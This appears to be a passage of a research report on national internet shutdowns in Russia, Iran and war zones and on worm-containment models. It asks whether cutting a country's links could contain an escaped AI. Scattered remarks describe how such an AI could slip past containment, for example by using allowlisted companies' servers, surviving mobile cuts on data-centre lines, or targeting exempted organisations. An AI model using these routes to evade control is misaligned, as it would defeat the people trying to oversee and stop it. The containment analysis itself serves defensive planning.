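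The Moscow Times (2025) reported that the rules could allow the authorities to disconnect Russia from the global internet in an emergency. Senior members of parliament denied any such plan, but one of them, Aleksei Chepa, said a full disconnection would happen only if there were "interference" in the September 2026 parliamentary elections, and that it would be temporary.

Another law gives the FSB a more direct power. The lower house of parliament approved the bill at first reading on 27 January 2026. Under that version, operators would have to suspend mobile, fixed-line and telephone services on an official order and would not be liable for the consequences, according to the British defence ministry, quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's FSB set to gain power to fully cut internet* (2026). CPJ's *Russia's State Duma advances bill allowing FSB to shut down internet* (2026) adds that a presidential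 decree or government resolution would determine the circumstances for a suspension.

Putin signed the law on 20 February. Bandouil (2026), in *Putin signs law enabling FSB to order individual internet and mobile disconnections*, describes it as a power to disconnect individuals, which is narrower than the blackouts earlier reports expected. This power would still be useful against an escaped AI, since the FSB could order an operator to disconnect one infected customer without disconnecting the rest of the country.

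### Mobile shutdowns and the allowlist

Mobile internet shutdowns spread across Russia from the spring of 2025, while officials were denying any plan to leave the global internet. The monitoring project Na Svyazi, which relies mainly on reports from users, has counted around 2,000 shutdowns a month since mid-2025, according to Russian Election Monitor's *Internet Down, Voting On* (2026).

The official reason for the mobile internet shutdowns is Ukrainian drones. Since 2024 Russians have increasingly found Russian SIM cards in drones they shot down, and a mobile connection lets a drone send back its position and even video. But only about 40 per cent of initial shutdowns coincided with a drone attack, and some took place in Siberia and the Far East, far from the front. Russian Election Monitor points out that the authorities may be acting in advance to protect military sites, so the mismatch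 alone doesn't prove another motive.

In August 2025 the digital ministry introduced an allowlist of services that would keep working on mobile networks during shutdowns. Officials add a service only if a federal body proposes it, the security agencies approve it, and all of its computing takes place in Russia, according to CNews' *Власти разрабатывают единые понятные правила, по которым сайты попадут в «белый список»* (2026). By spring 2026 the list included more than 500 services.

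In March 2026, mobile internet failed in central Moscow, and the authorities used the allowlist there on a large scale for the first time. Zair-Bek (2026), in *Kremlin Tests Out Its ‘Nuclear Option’ for the Internet in Russia*, describes couriers who could not work and useless card terminals, while the state services portal and the railway's websites still loaded, with some trouble. Residents found that the restrictions could change from one street to the next. The shutdown lasted nearly three weeks.

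The newspaper Kommersant estimated that Moscow businesses lost between 3 and 5 billion roubles in the first five days, or 0.6 to 1 billion a day. Chatham House's *Moscow internet blackouts* (2026) also gives an upper figure of 1 billion roubles a day, about £9.4 million. If losses had continued at that rate, the whole shutdown would have cost close to 20 billion roubles. These are early, rough estimates, and *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026), from the Polish research institute OSW, suggests that the true cost could be several times higher once companies pay to adapt.

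All this disruption was on mobile networks, which OSW estimates carry 50 to 70 per cent of Russian data traffic. Data centres don't rely on mobile networks to connect to the internet. Although the authorities also slowed some fixed broadband, notably in St Petersburg, a copy of an AI on a rented server in Moscow could probably have kept working throughout the shutdown. It might also have had less trouble getting online than the people best placed to notice it.

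### The September elections and afterwards

Russia voted for a new parliament from 18 to 20 September 2026. On the eve of voting, the head of the election commission warned of possible "unintentional" disruptions to mobile internet. Officials had installed extra Wi-Fi at polling stations and put election websites on the allowlist, according to *Отключение мобильного интернета в России 18-20 сентября* on the technology site AppleInsider.ru. RFE/RL's *Russian Authorities Claim Cyberattacks On Voting Systems In Duma Election* reported that officials then claimed voting systems had come under cyberattack. The alleged attacks were close to the interference that Chepa had named as grounds for a full disconnection, but no reports of a national cut followed.

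The government did restrict access from abroad. Russians outside the country could open some voting sites but could not log in. In one test from a server in Germany, the state services portal and its identity system did not work at all. Researchers cited in UNN's *Russians abroad have begun to be blocked from accessing online voting* (2026) called this "reverse blocking". They could not tell how widespread it was, because some foreign connections still got through. Such a block keeps people abroad from reaching Russian machines without interrupting anyone inside the country, so it would hinder outside engineers trying to remove an AI much more than the AI itself.

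During the vote, several regions in the Far East, including Sakhalin, Kamchatka and Magadan, lost internet and phone service for hours. The head of Rostelecom blamed sabotage, saying that someone had toppled a pylon on Sakhalin and cut a fibre cable in several places in Khabarovsk territory, according to Focus' *Вибори в РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian report. Whoever was responsible, damage at a few points cut off a huge area, which suggests that some parts of Russia have far fewer possible routes for traffic than others.

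Restrictions continued through the autumn. From 27 to 29 October the authorities limited mobile internet in central Moscow during two international meetings. On 23 November people in Moscow and St Petersburg reported failures of both home and mobile internet, with no known cause, according to Meduza's *Moscow and St. Petersburg residents report disruptions to mobile and home internet* (2026). Customers of all five operators complained. Antipov (2026) notes in the headline of *«Белый список» не спас, домашний Wi-Fi тоже подводит* that the allowlist did not help this time. In Buryatia, in eastern Siberia, the authorities intend to keep mobile internet off until the end of the war, according to UA.News' *W Rosji zaczną odłączać niezarejestrowane smartfony od sieci komórkowej*.

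The digital ministry has also been working on limits on each user's foreign traffic. An earlier proposal would have charged mobile customers more above 15 gigabytes, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Continues Creation of Sovereign National Internet*. At 15 gigabytes per person, moving the weights of a 600-gigabyte AI model across the border would use up the allowance of 40 subscribers. This would only inconvenience an AI with access to 40 phones, and it wouldn't affect one using a data centre's line if the limit applied only to mobile customers.

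### How hard would a full cut be?

Zair-Bek, a Russian human rights activist, argues that Russia is hard to isolate because it has thousands of independent operators and dozens of exchange points. Iran and Belarus send all their foreign traffic through one or a few bottlenecks that the state controls. Alexander Simonenko, technical director of the security company Xilant, told Realnoe Vremya that the internet has no single switch and that traffic can take another route when one fails.

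If the aim is only to cut foreign links, the number of lines that cross the border matters more than the number of operators. A small provider in Omsk that buys its foreign access from Rostelecom loses it when Rostelecom does. The 2019 law gives Roskomnadzor a register of the cross-border lines and authority over their owners. Simonenko's point about rerouting still applies, because if one owner fails to comply, traffic from much of the country could flow out through that owner's line.

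Keeping Russia's own services running would be harder. Traffic between two Russian users often passes through other countries, Leonid Konik of the consultancy ComNews Research told Forbes, so foreign and domestic traffic are difficult to separate in real time. The cut in Dagestan also took down some Yandex services. A government willing to accept that damage could probably disconnect most of Russia fairly quickly, but the tests so far don't show that the domestic network would keep working.

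Others see no need for a full cut if an allowlist is enough. Zair-Bek thinks the government wants to extend the list to the whole internet and is holding it ready as a "nuclear option" for a crisis that threatens its survival, much as Iran has used its own lists. An allowlist makes sense for controlling what people read because a few mobile companies serve most phones, and encryption alone cannot disguise a banned site as a permitted one.

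On 12 November 2026 the digital minister said that the list had more than 900 services and was close to the most that operators' equipment could handle, according to Kommersant's *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* (2026). Russian companies depend on far more services than that. Mobile operators also add their own partners, so the lists differ between operators. If five or so mobile operators cannot keep to the same list, thousands of fixed-line providers are unlikely to manage it without a great deal of work.

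The FSB has complained of a more serious leak, in which people have set up VPNs and banned material on computing infrastructure that some owners of allowlisted services provide to other customers. If an escaped AI could rent or break into a machine at one of those companies, the filters might treat its traffic as that of a permitted service. The rule that all computing must be in Russia would not exclude a copy on a Russian server either.

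## Wartime shutdowns: Iran in 2025 and 2026, and cuts imposed by an enemy

Iran has carried out the full disconnection that Russia has only rehearsed. Since June 2025 its government has cut about 90 million people off from the foreign internet three times: during a war with Israel, during nationwide protests, and after the United States and Israel attacked in February 2026. The last cut lasted 87 days. Researchers abroad tracked all three, so Iran provides the best evidence of how quickly a state can close its network border and how much traffic still gets through.

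### The National Information Network

Iran's foreign traffic passes through two gateways. One is run by IPM, a research institute that opened the country's first connection in the 1990s and still mainly serves universities. The other is run by the state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC), which carries almost everything else. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) cites reports that the government also controls all the major telecom operators in one way or another. An order to cut foreign traffic therefore has to reach very few people.

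Obeying that order used to disable much of the economy along with the foreign web. Iran's domestic network, the National Information Network (NIN), reduces the damage. Doug Madory, who now works for the monitoring company Kentik, helped map it from servers inside Iran in 2012, when the state was beginning to build it. His *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (2026) explains that Iranian networks were passing one another traffic for private addresses, which routers on the public internet do not carry. A machine with only a private address cannot receive a connection from abroad even when the gateways are open, so a foreign engineer looking for a copy of an escaped AI there could never contact the machine directly.

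The domestic network now carries banking, government portals, maps, the ride-hailing app Snapp and several messaging apps. Madory argues that governments are more willing to order shutdowns when they cost less. In the autumn of 2022 the authorities tried to save money another way, by switching off the mobile networks from 4 p.m. until around midnight on 13 consecutive days while leaving fixed lines on.

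Their method has also changed. In November 2019 Iran relied mostly on withdrawing route announcements, which made whole networks unreachable for about a week. Filterwatch's *IRAN* (2026), a technical analysis from an Iran-focused project of the human rights organisation Miaan Group, calls this "blunt force", because an operator that withdraws a route cannot keep favoured users behind it online. In each later national cut, the government left most routes in place and blocked the traffic instead.

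### How outsiders measure a shutdown

A researcher abroad can check whether Iranian networks still announce routes, but an announced route doesn't show that traffic sent along it arrives.

To test that, IODA, a monitoring project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, sends small messages to 4.2 million blocks of addresses around the world at least once every ten minutes and counts the replies. This method, called active probing, can miss local shutdowns in Iran because many customers there share a few public addresses. A machine that replies to a probe may also be unable to open any foreign website.

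Traffic volume better reflects what people experience. Kentik estimates it from records that network operators share, and Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for millions of sites, counts the requests that reach its servers. IODA also runs a "telescope", a range of unused addresses that receives only stray traffic, much of it from computers scanning the internet for others to attack. When a country's stray traffic stops, its infected machines probably can't reach the outside internet either.

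These measures can differ widely. During the January 2026 cut, Iranian networks still announced 98.14 per cent of their usual address space under IPv4, the older and more common addressing system, but only about 3 per cent of probes got an answer and traffic was close to zero. When service returned in May, NetBlocks put connectivity at 86 per cent of its earlier level, while Kentik put traffic at about 40 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown* (2026). Both figures can be right, because most devices could connect again but connections were slow and the authorities still heavily restricted YouTube and Instagram.

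Even two measures of traffic can differ. Cloudflare found that IPv6, the newer addressing system, accounted for about 12 per cent of web requests from Iran before the January cut, while Kentik put it at less than 1 per cent of the data entering the country.

### June 2025: a cut measured from inside

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. Researchers at Paderborn University in Germany were testing Iranian censorship at the time, from a server they had rented in Iran. *Insights into an Iranian Internet Shutdown*, by Anonymous, Niere and colleagues, describes what the server recorded during the shutdown.

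Before the attack, the censors blocked about 15 per cent of the 9,000 popular website names the researchers tested. In the following days they blocked the newer web protocol QUIC entirely, along with almost all DNS queries sent by one of the two usual methods. The last test results date from 13:10 UTC (16:40 in Iran) on 18 June. By 14:00 UTC the researchers could not reach the server, and they did not regain access until 25 June.

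Estimates of this shutdown's length vary. Anonymous and colleagues put the complete outage at about two days, while Filterwatch gives 60.5 hours in one place and four days in another. Aceto and colleagues count about two weeks, including the disruption before and after. The rented server was unreachable for seven days, because some networks recovered much later than others. One server can't represent a whole country, but it shows that some machines can stay isolated for days after the country as a whole reconnects.

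Aceto and colleagues report that traffic fell by 90 per cent, and Filterwatch reports a fall of up to 97 per cent. Iran's networks remained visible in the routing tables, as Cui also found, which is why Miaan Group's *Iran's 'Stealth Blackout'* (2025) gives the shutdown that name. The domestic network kept running, and so did some foreign connections. The address of GitHub, a site for sharing software, was on the allowlist, so Iranians used the site to compare notes during the shutdown.

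### January 2026: even the domestic network fails

Protests over prices and the falling currency began on 28 December 2025. The authorities first slowed or cut connections in particular districts, including the area around Tehran's Grand Bazaar. These cuts barely showed in national traffic figures, but Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* reports an early sign. On the mobile network Irancell, the share of requests using the newest version of the web protocol fell from as high as 40 per cent to 5 per cent by the evening of 31 December.

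Aceto and colleagues also found in Cloudflare's data for those days that requests that looked human had dropped to about 35 per cent of their maximum by 4 January, while the share from automated programs had risen. They suggest that people gave up on bad connections while programs kept trying. This is plausible, though a national holiday on 2 January may have played a part. An escaped AI could wait out a bad connection just as it could the Great Firewall's three-minute blocks.

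On 8 January, at 11:42 UTC, TIC began withdrawing its IPv6 routes. The rest of the traffic started to drop at 16:30 UTC (8 p.m. in Tehran) and had almost stopped by 18:45. TIC then disconnected from several foreign carriers, including Russia's Rostelecom.

Filterwatch says that the Supreme National Security Council gave TIC the order, and that TIC removed IPv6 first to push everyone onto IPv4, where Iran's inspection equipment works better. Removing IPv6 makes more sense as preparation for the weeks afterwards, when the state wanted to let selected traffic through and inspect it, because it would have been of little use in the few hours before everything stopped.

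This cut went much further than the one in June. The authorities also shut down the domestic network, mobile phones, landlines and even the special SIM cards that give trusted people unfiltered access. Banks and shops lost the services that the state had spent more than a decade building for use during shutdowns. Of the three cuts, only this one would have seriously hampered a program spreading between machines inside Iran, and the authorities did not keep it up for long.

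Iran restored text messages on 15 and 16 January, domestic platforms on the 17th and Google's search engine on the 18th. A larger recovery came on 27 January. Because service returned in stages, counts of the shutdown's length differ. Aceto and colleagues count ten days, IODA nearly twenty, and Anonymous and colleagues more than three weeks, until 1 February.

Filterwatch cites an estimated loss of 5 trillion tomans a day, or about $31 million at the exchange rate implied by its price examples.

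On 12 February traffic was still at 58.9 per cent of its earlier level, and the authorities had begun blocking anything they had not approved. Merchants who wanted foreign access through Tehran's Chamber of Commerce had to prove their identity in person, register a fixed address and sign a pledge not to misuse the connection.

### The 87-day cut

American and Israeli air strikes began on the morning of 28 February. Most Iranian traffic stopped at 07:06 UTC and much of the rest at 11:47, according to *Internet and Airstrikes* (Madory, 2026). The cut therefore took nearly five hours from the first drop to the last, about twice as long as in January.

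Estimates of how much connectivity remained vary. Aceto and colleagues collected figures of about 4 per cent from NetBlocks, 1 per cent from the security company Whisper and less than 0.1 per cent from Cloudflare. Madory put the remaining traffic below 1 per cent. These groups measure different things, so their figures give a range for how closed the country was and can't be averaged.

Again, most routes stayed up. Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026) describes one exception, in which more than 20 small networks withdrew their routes for 26 hours, apparently because the company that connected them did so. They held only about 3 per cent of Iran's address space.

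This time the domestic network kept running with little disruption. It suffered some damage starting on 1 March, when several unrelated networks went down at once. Filterwatch attributes these outages to possible bomb damage to cables or power supplies. Since 11 January, the state-owned company Pars Oil & Gas had been isolating itself overnight by withdrawing its routes every evening and announcing them again the next morning. After 28 February it stayed offline until 8 March.

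| | June 2025 | January 2026 | February–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the national cut (UTC) | 18 June, about 13:00 | 8 January, 16:30 | 28 February, 07:06 |
| Time until traffic was near zero | About 7 hours | 2 hours 15 minutes | 4 hours 41 minutes |
| Near-total phase | 2 to 4 days | About 10 days | 87 days |
| IPv4 routes still announced | Nearly all | 98 per cent | About 97 per cent at the lowest |
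| Domestic network | Kept running | Failed for over a week | Kept running |

Ordinary service also came back by accident for 40 minutes on 12 March, when Iran's main fixed-line operator had trouble with its routing. Madory thinks the fault may have temporarily removed the block. If a state leaves its routes in place and relies on filters, a fault in the filters can reconnect people by accident.

Internet access in Iran began to return on the afternoon of 26 May, after a 2,093-hour shutdown, according to *Internet restored in Iran, but with restrictions* (Dovhaniuk, 2026). New Lines Magazine's *Iran’s Internet Blackout Was Decades in the Making* calls it the longest shutdown recorded in any country. But *Iran’s Internet Blackout* (Madory, 2026) notes that Libya's 2011 shutdown lasted nearly six months, though it affected a population about one-fifteenth the size.

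A member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce told Reuters that direct losses came to between $30 million and $40 million a day, or nearly $80 million with indirect losses, according to Shafaq News' *Iran restores internet access after months of restrictions*. Over 87 days, that adds up to between $2.6 billion and $3.5 billion in direct losses, and about $7 billion in all. Dovhaniuk reports a loss of only $6 million a day, but doesn't explain what it covers. The lower estimates roughly match the loss in January, when the domestic network was also down, so having that network did not make the cut cheap.

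### Who stayed online

The government chose who kept access to the global internet. Newsrooms, state offices and holders of "white SIM" cards had it from the first hours of the wartime cut. In March a government spokesperson confirmed that the state was granting access to those who could "better deliver the message".

*Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026), by ASL19, a group that helps Iranians get round censorship, looks at 97 verified X accounts based in Iran. During the ten days of the January cut, 64 of them published 1,368 posts, about 137 a day. During the second cut, between 28 February and 23 April, 90 of them published 40,591, about 740 a day. ASL19 started from a website that tracks accounts active during shutdowns, so its sample can't show how many Iranians had access, but it does show that the same sort of people used their access far more in the second cut.

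Companies could also pay for foreign access. A mobile operator offered it early in the war, and a plan called Pro Internet, which required a business licence and an identity check, began with only 500 users. Ordinary foreign traffic cost about 5 cents a gigabyte, and traffic to sites that Iran normally blocks cost about 25 cents. The government formally introduced the scheme on 14 April, according to IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026). Other operators advertised it, and Madory found that the allowed traffic kept growing and soon far exceeded the small amount that got through in January.

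Aceto and colleagues cite an estimate that activists and others had also smuggled about 50,000 Starlink satellite terminals into Iran since 2022. In January the government jammed the signals, and some areas lost up to 80 per cent of the data while others had little trouble. In early March Filterwatch saw no direct jamming for two days, but the price of a terminal had doubled to as much as $4,000.

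Owners of Starlink terminals often share their connection, which Filterwatch thinks can multiply a terminal's reach by up to 20. If all 50,000 terminals had worked and every owner had shared that widely, they would have served a million people, just over 1 per cent of the population. The real number was surely much lower. A recent law treats using Starlink as espionage, which carries the death penalty.

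Domestic services could carry messages without any foreign link. Filterwatch estimated that the messaging app Delta Chat had around a million active accounts on servers inside Iran during the wartime cut. Those users could write to each other but not to anyone abroad. Copies of an AI in several Iranian data centres might likewise have been able to communicate with each other but not with systems abroad.

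### After the restoration

People were online again in June, but service was worse. *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026) reported at the end of the month that speeds had dropped further and that Instagram and TikTok were very hard to open even with a VPN. According to RFE/RL's *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill*, lawmakers have received a new draft law to tighten control of the internet, and critics compare it to an earlier bill that caused an outcry and was abandoned.

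In November the head of Iran's national cyberspace centre, Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, said that restrictions would continue. According to Report's *Iran launches domestic satellite internet project to counter Starlink* (2026), he also admitted that the domestic network had not reached its target, but said that banking, ride-hailing and messaging worked fully without foreign links. The authorities' behaviour in the spring supports his claim about those three services. The domestic network would be much less adequate for a program that needed software from abroad.

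The domestic network also needs electricity. By 1 December Tehran had scheduled two-hour power cuts three times a week because of the continuing conflict and an American blockade of Iranian ports, according to El Nuevo Día's *La guerra agrava la crisis de servicios básicos en Irán* (2026). Officials fear that the January protests will resume as their anniversary approaches. War and protest have each led to a national internet shutdown in the past year.

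### Cuts that a government did not choose

The Iranian government wanted the shutdown and owned the gateways, but in occupied Kherson, Gaza and Sudan somebody else controlled at least part of the connection.

Russian forces took the Ukrainian city of Kherson in March 2022. On 30 April internet service across the region failed, and when it came back, a local provider's traffic ran through a Crimean company and then through Russia. Service returned to Ukrainian routes a few days later, but from the end of May the occupiers moved more and more networks onto Russian routes, exposing residents to Russian censorship. The networks returned to Ukrainian routes after Ukraine retook the city in November.

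Kherson was rarely isolated for long. Russian companies took control of its connection to the outside, and Ukrainian authorities lost their power over the providers. An escaped AI running on a server there would have stayed connected to the world through Russia, while the people legally responsible for removing it could no longer enter the building.

Gaza's main cables run through Israel, which also controls much of the equipment and fuel that enters the territory. On the evening of 27 October 2023, as Israel expanded its ground operation, nearly all phone and internet service stopped for about a day and a half. Paltel, the main Palestinian operator, said bombing had destroyed the last international routes. American officials told reporters that they believed Israel was responsible and that they had pressed it to restore service. More blackouts followed, including one of about a week in January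 2024. Damaged cables and a lack of fuel were among the causes.

In Gaza, Israel largely controlled whether connections were cut or repaired. Some residents near the edges of the territory still connected through Israeli or Egyptian mobile masts, so control of the cables did not stop every signal.

In February 2024, ten months into the war between Sudan's army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the country's three main operators went offline within a few days. Telecom staff and rights groups blamed the RSF, which held the area of Khartoum where the operators had their data centres. The international cables come ashore in Port Sudan, which the army-led government controlled. They were not the cause of the blackout, but with the operators offline they had little to connect to.

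One operator restored partial service within about two weeks by running its network from Port Sudan. Rights groups estimated that nearly 30 million people were still offline after a month. In RSF areas, people paid to use Starlink terminals, and fighters often controlled access to them. So a force that owned none of the gateways disconnected most of a large country for weeks, on both sides of the front line.

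### How fast, how complete and how long

Iran needed between two and seven hours to bring its internet traffic close to zero. These times start at the first sharp drop, so they exclude the time officials took to decide and, in June and January at least, days of smaller restrictions. A state that has prepared can cut most of its cross-border traffic within hours, though a country with as many cross-border lines as Russia would probably need longer, and nobody has timed it.

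No Iranian cut was complete. The January cut came closest, but it required the authorities to disable their own services, and they began restoring access after about ten days. The wartime cut lasted nearly nine times as long and had many more gaps, which grew as companies and officials obtained exceptions. Both differences may have political causes, since the government had crushed the protests by mid-January while the war went on. But the exceptions also relieved some of the pressure to end the cut, as Madory points out, so a shutdown is likely to become less complete the longer it lasts.

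The wartime cut ended on the president's order, as negotiators seemed close to a lasting truce, although the equipment could have kept the border closed for longer. For almost three months, the government had accepted the costs to about 10 million people who depend on the digital economy. A state that feared an escaped AI might accept similar costs, but its banks, ministries and exporters would also demand exceptions.

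The Iranian exceptions depended on who a person was and what they might publish. The published accounts don't suggest that anyone checked what was running on their computers, so an infected machine in an approved newsroom would probably have kept its foreign connection. Data from IODA's telescope give some support for this. In April, while almost everyone in Iran was still cut off, stray traffic from the country rose slightly, including on Irancell, one of the operators that sold Internet Pro.

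## Whether cutting links stops code that spreads itself: worm models and outbreaks

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network without help from users. Worms have crossed borders since 1988, so they provide some evidence on whether cutting a country's links would stop an escaped AI, although an AI is much larger and needs far better hardware.

On 19 July 2001 a worm called Code Red began breaking into web servers through a known flaw in Microsoft's software. Within fourteen hours it had infected almost 360,000 machines. Administrators blocked web traffic into their networks or disconnected infected servers by hand, which protected some networks but did not stop the outbreak. Owners took sixteen days to fix most of the machines, and thousands still had the flaw after six weeks. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) used data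 from this outbreak to work out how fast and how complete a containment system would have to be.

### How fast a randomly spreading worm grows

They borrowed the susceptible–infected model from epidemiology, which divides vulnerable machines into those already infected and those not yet infected. Nobody repairs anything while the outbreak lasts. If *i* is the infected share, it changes over time as

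di/dt = βi(1 − i)

The contact rate β is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches each second. The factor *i* speeds up the outbreak as more machines join in, and 1 − *i* slows it as more attacks land on machines that are already infected. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

i(t) = e^(β(t − T)) / (1 + e^(β(t − T)))

where *T* is the moment when half of the vulnerable machines are infected.

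Code Red generated its targets at random from the roughly 4.3 billion possible IPv4 addresses. Moore and colleagues assumed 360,000 vulnerable machines and 10 probes a second from each infected one. About one probe in 12,000 would hit a vulnerable machine, so β is 10 × 360,000 / 2³², or about 0.00084 per second. An infected machine takes about 20 minutes on average to find its first victim. Since the victims also start probing, the number of infected machines doubles about every 14 minutes.

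The simulated worm spreads somewhat faster than the real one did, with the equation giving a peak of about 4,500 new infections a minute, compared with about 2,000 in the real outbreak. One likely reason is that every simulated probe that hits a vulnerable machine infects it immediately.

Luck in the first few minutes also strongly affects how far a worm spreads. After four hours the simulated worm had infected 55 per cent of vulnerable machines on average, but in the worst 5 per cent of runs it had infected 80 per cent or more. A defence designed for the average outbreak would often fail, so for their later results the researchers gave the infection level that 95 per cent of outbreaks stayed below.

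### How quickly and how widely to block it

The simulations varied the reaction time (from the first sign of infection until the block is working), the method of blocking and the number of networks taking part. Moore and colleagues compared blacklisting, which drops all traffic from addresses known to be infected, with content filtering, which drops any traffic that matches a fingerprint of the worm. They called a defence completely effective if no more than 1 per cent of vulnerable machines were infected after 24 hours, which they considered about the shortest time in which specialists could produce and distribute a cure.

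When every machine on the internet took part, blacklisting worked only if the reaction time was under about 20 minutes. An infected machine needs 20 minutes to find a victim, so if defenders block it sooner, it infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak dies out. With a reaction time of two hours or more, the worm infected every vulnerable machine within a day.

Content filtering worked with a reaction time of up to two hours, because a single fingerprint stops every copy. Starting from one machine, the equation gives about 420 infected machines after two hours, so a filter started at that point can still confine the worm to a tiny share of machines. The advantage disappears if the worm rewrites its code each time it copies itself, since every copy then needs its own fingerprint.

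Faster worms leave much less time to respond. At 100 probes a second, ten times the Code Red rate, blacklisting had to start within 3 minutes, or content filtering within 18 minutes, to keep infections to 10 per cent. At 1,000 probes a second, even content filtering had to start within 2 minutes. Iran's fastest national internet cut took more than two hours.

These limits all assume that everyone takes part. For a more realistic test, Moore and colleagues placed about 339,000 of the machines Code Red had infected on a map of the 11,582 autonomous systems visible in July 2001. They set the reaction time to two hours and tried content filters in different places.

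Filters at the edges of customer networks worked poorly. Even when 75 per cent of autonomous systems took part, the worm infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines in a day. Filters at the largest internet providers worked much better because so much traffic passes through them. Filtering by the 20 largest protected most machines, and filtering by the 40 largest kept infections below 5 per cent.

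Filters at the 100 largest providers covered 99.7 per cent of the paths between autonomous systems and 98.9 per cent of the paths between individual machines. In the simulation, a worm sending 100 probes a second still infected at least 18 per cent of vulnerable machines within a day through the few open paths, even when the filters reacted in under a second. When every autonomous system took part, coverage between machines was still only 99.3 per cent, presumably because traffic that stays inside one network does not pass through a filter.

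These results favour a state with few gateways, such as Iran. They also show that containment is demanding, because the remaining 1 per cent of paths matters much more with a fast worm than a slow one.

### What a closed border would buy

Unlike these filters, a national border blocks only foreign traffic. Machines inside the country can still infect each other, so the main thing a closed border can do is delay the first infection. The following calculation is an illustration based on the early, exponential part of the worm's growth, not a result from the 2003 paper.

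Suppose that the number of infected machines abroad grows as e^(rt), where *r* is the growth rate. If each of them infects machines across the border at a small rate *c*, the expected number of crossings by time *t* is about (c/r)e^(rt). This reaches one at t = ln(r/c)/r. If a cut blocks all but 1/*f* of cross-border contact, *c* becomes c/f, and the expected first arrival moves back by

delay = ln(f) / r

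A cut that blocks 99.7 per cent of contact leaves 1/333 of it, so *f* is 333. The natural logarithm of 333 is about 5.8, and dividing that by Code Red's rate of 0.00084 per second gives a delay of nearly two hours. The same cut would delay a program that doubles weekly by about eight weeks.

| Cross-border contact blocked | Code Red | Ten times faster than Code Red | Doubling once a week |
|---|---|---|---|
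| 90 per cent | 46 minutes | 5 minutes | 3.3 weeks |
| 98.9 per cent | 1.5 hours | 9 minutes | 6.5 weeks |
| 99.7 per cent | 1.9 hours | 12 minutes | 8.4 weeks |
| 99.99 per cent | 3 hours | 18 minutes | 13.3 weeks |

A given cut delays a program by the same number of doublings, however fast it spreads. Reducing the remaining contact tenfold adds only about 3.3 doublings. Estimates of the traffic left during Iran's wartime cut in 2026 ranged from 4 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. If traffic were a fair measure of contact, which is doubtful, the delay would be from 4.6 to 10 or more doublings. For a program that doubles weekly, that is about five to ten weeks or more.

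Iran kept its internet border closed for 87 days, long enough for a program that doubles about once a week to double about 12 times. The cut would have delayed the program's expected arrival by the full 87 days only if it had blocked about 99.98 per cent of cross-border contact from the start.

A delay helps only if people use it to repair machines or remove copies, since the program keeps growing abroad and can cross as soon as the border reopens. With Code Red, two extra hours would have helped little for owners who took sixteen days to repair their machines, but eight weeks would have been ample.

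The calculation also depends on the cut being in place before the first copy crosses. In a simulation, the Code Red worm infected more than half of the vulnerable machines in four hours, about as long as Iran took to close its border in February 2026. A program that spreads slowly gives the government more time to act, but it may also be harder to notice, so a copy could cross before anyone orders the cut.

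The formula gives an average. The first copy has about a 12 per cent chance of arriving at least three doublings before the calculated date, which means at least three weeks early if doubling takes a week. The formula also assumes that the leak stays the same size, but Iran's leak grew as more companies and officials got exceptions.

The largest assumption is that the program spreads at random and so finds the open paths only by chance. If it searches for them, or if its targets are the organisations with exemptions, a cut that blocks 99.7 per cent of traffic might barely delay it.

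Random spread also makes isolation look more useful after the first infection. If a country with a tenth of the world's vulnerable machines closed its border, an infected machine inside would find victims at a tenth of the previous rate, because it would still probe addresses worldwide. Code Red's doubling time inside the country would rise from 14 minutes to more than two hours. Two other worms of 2001, Code Red II and Nimda, preferred addresses near the machine they had already infected, so a closed border would slow them much less.

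Moore and colleagues also cited proposals for worms that carry a prepared list of targets and for worms that hide inside ordinary connections. They thought such designs might make most practical defences useless.

Briesemeister, Porras and Tiwari's *Model Checking of Worm Quarantine and Counter-Quarantine under a Group Defense* (2005) tested a scheme in which a local network's router warns a group of other routers when one of its machines contacts too many new addresses. Routers that receive enough warnings start filtering traffic. The scheme had slowed random worms in earlier simulations. The researchers then used software to check every possible sequence of events in models of up to nine networks, and found sequences of infection that defeated the quarantine. Nine networks are very few, but the result is a reason to doubt larger quarantines that use the same rules.

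### WannaCry on closed networks

On the evening of 12 May 2017, Beijing time, a worm called WannaCry began encrypting files on Windows computers around the world and demanding about $300 in bitcoin to unlock them. It spread through a flaw in Windows file sharing, which uses port 445. Microsoft had released a patch in March, and in April hackers had leaked a US National Security Agency tool for exploiting the flaw.

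Most Chinese internet providers had already blocked port 445, according to Global Voices' *Why is China Home to Half of the Computers Infected With WannaCry* (2017), but many universities, police offices and petrol stations had not. By 14 May half of the infected addresses were in China. The security company Qihoo 360 counted about 29,000 victims there, but news outlets disagreed about what it had counted. Caixin Global's *‘WannaCry’ Ransomware Hijacks China’s Schools, Government Agencies* (2017) describes them as internet addresses, TechNode (2017) as organisations and Sixth Tone as individual computers. One address can serve hundreds of machines, so the number of infected computers could have been much higher.

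Southwest University's internal network and student payment cards stopped working. Card and online payments failed at petrol stations run by China National Petroleum Corporation. The company disconnected the stations' networks for 12 hours on Saturday, and more than 80 per cent of the affected stations had recovered by Sunday.

The Chinese security company Antiy found in its technical report on WannaCry, *安天针对勒索蠕虫“魔窟”（WANNACRY）的深度分析报告* (2017), that many of the Chinese victims were on networks that their owners had isolated from the internet. Once inside a network, the worm attacked other local addresses as well as random ones elsewhere, so one infected laptop would have been enough to start an outbreak. Some of these networks may also have been less isolated than their owners believed.

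Isolation made WannaCry more harmful in one way. Before doing anything else, the worm tried to open a long, meaningless web address, and it spread and encrypted files only if the connection failed. A researcher known as MalwareTech, of the security company Kryptos Logic, noticed that nobody owned the address and registered it within about a day of the outbreak. After that, the worm kept working only on machines that could not reach the address.

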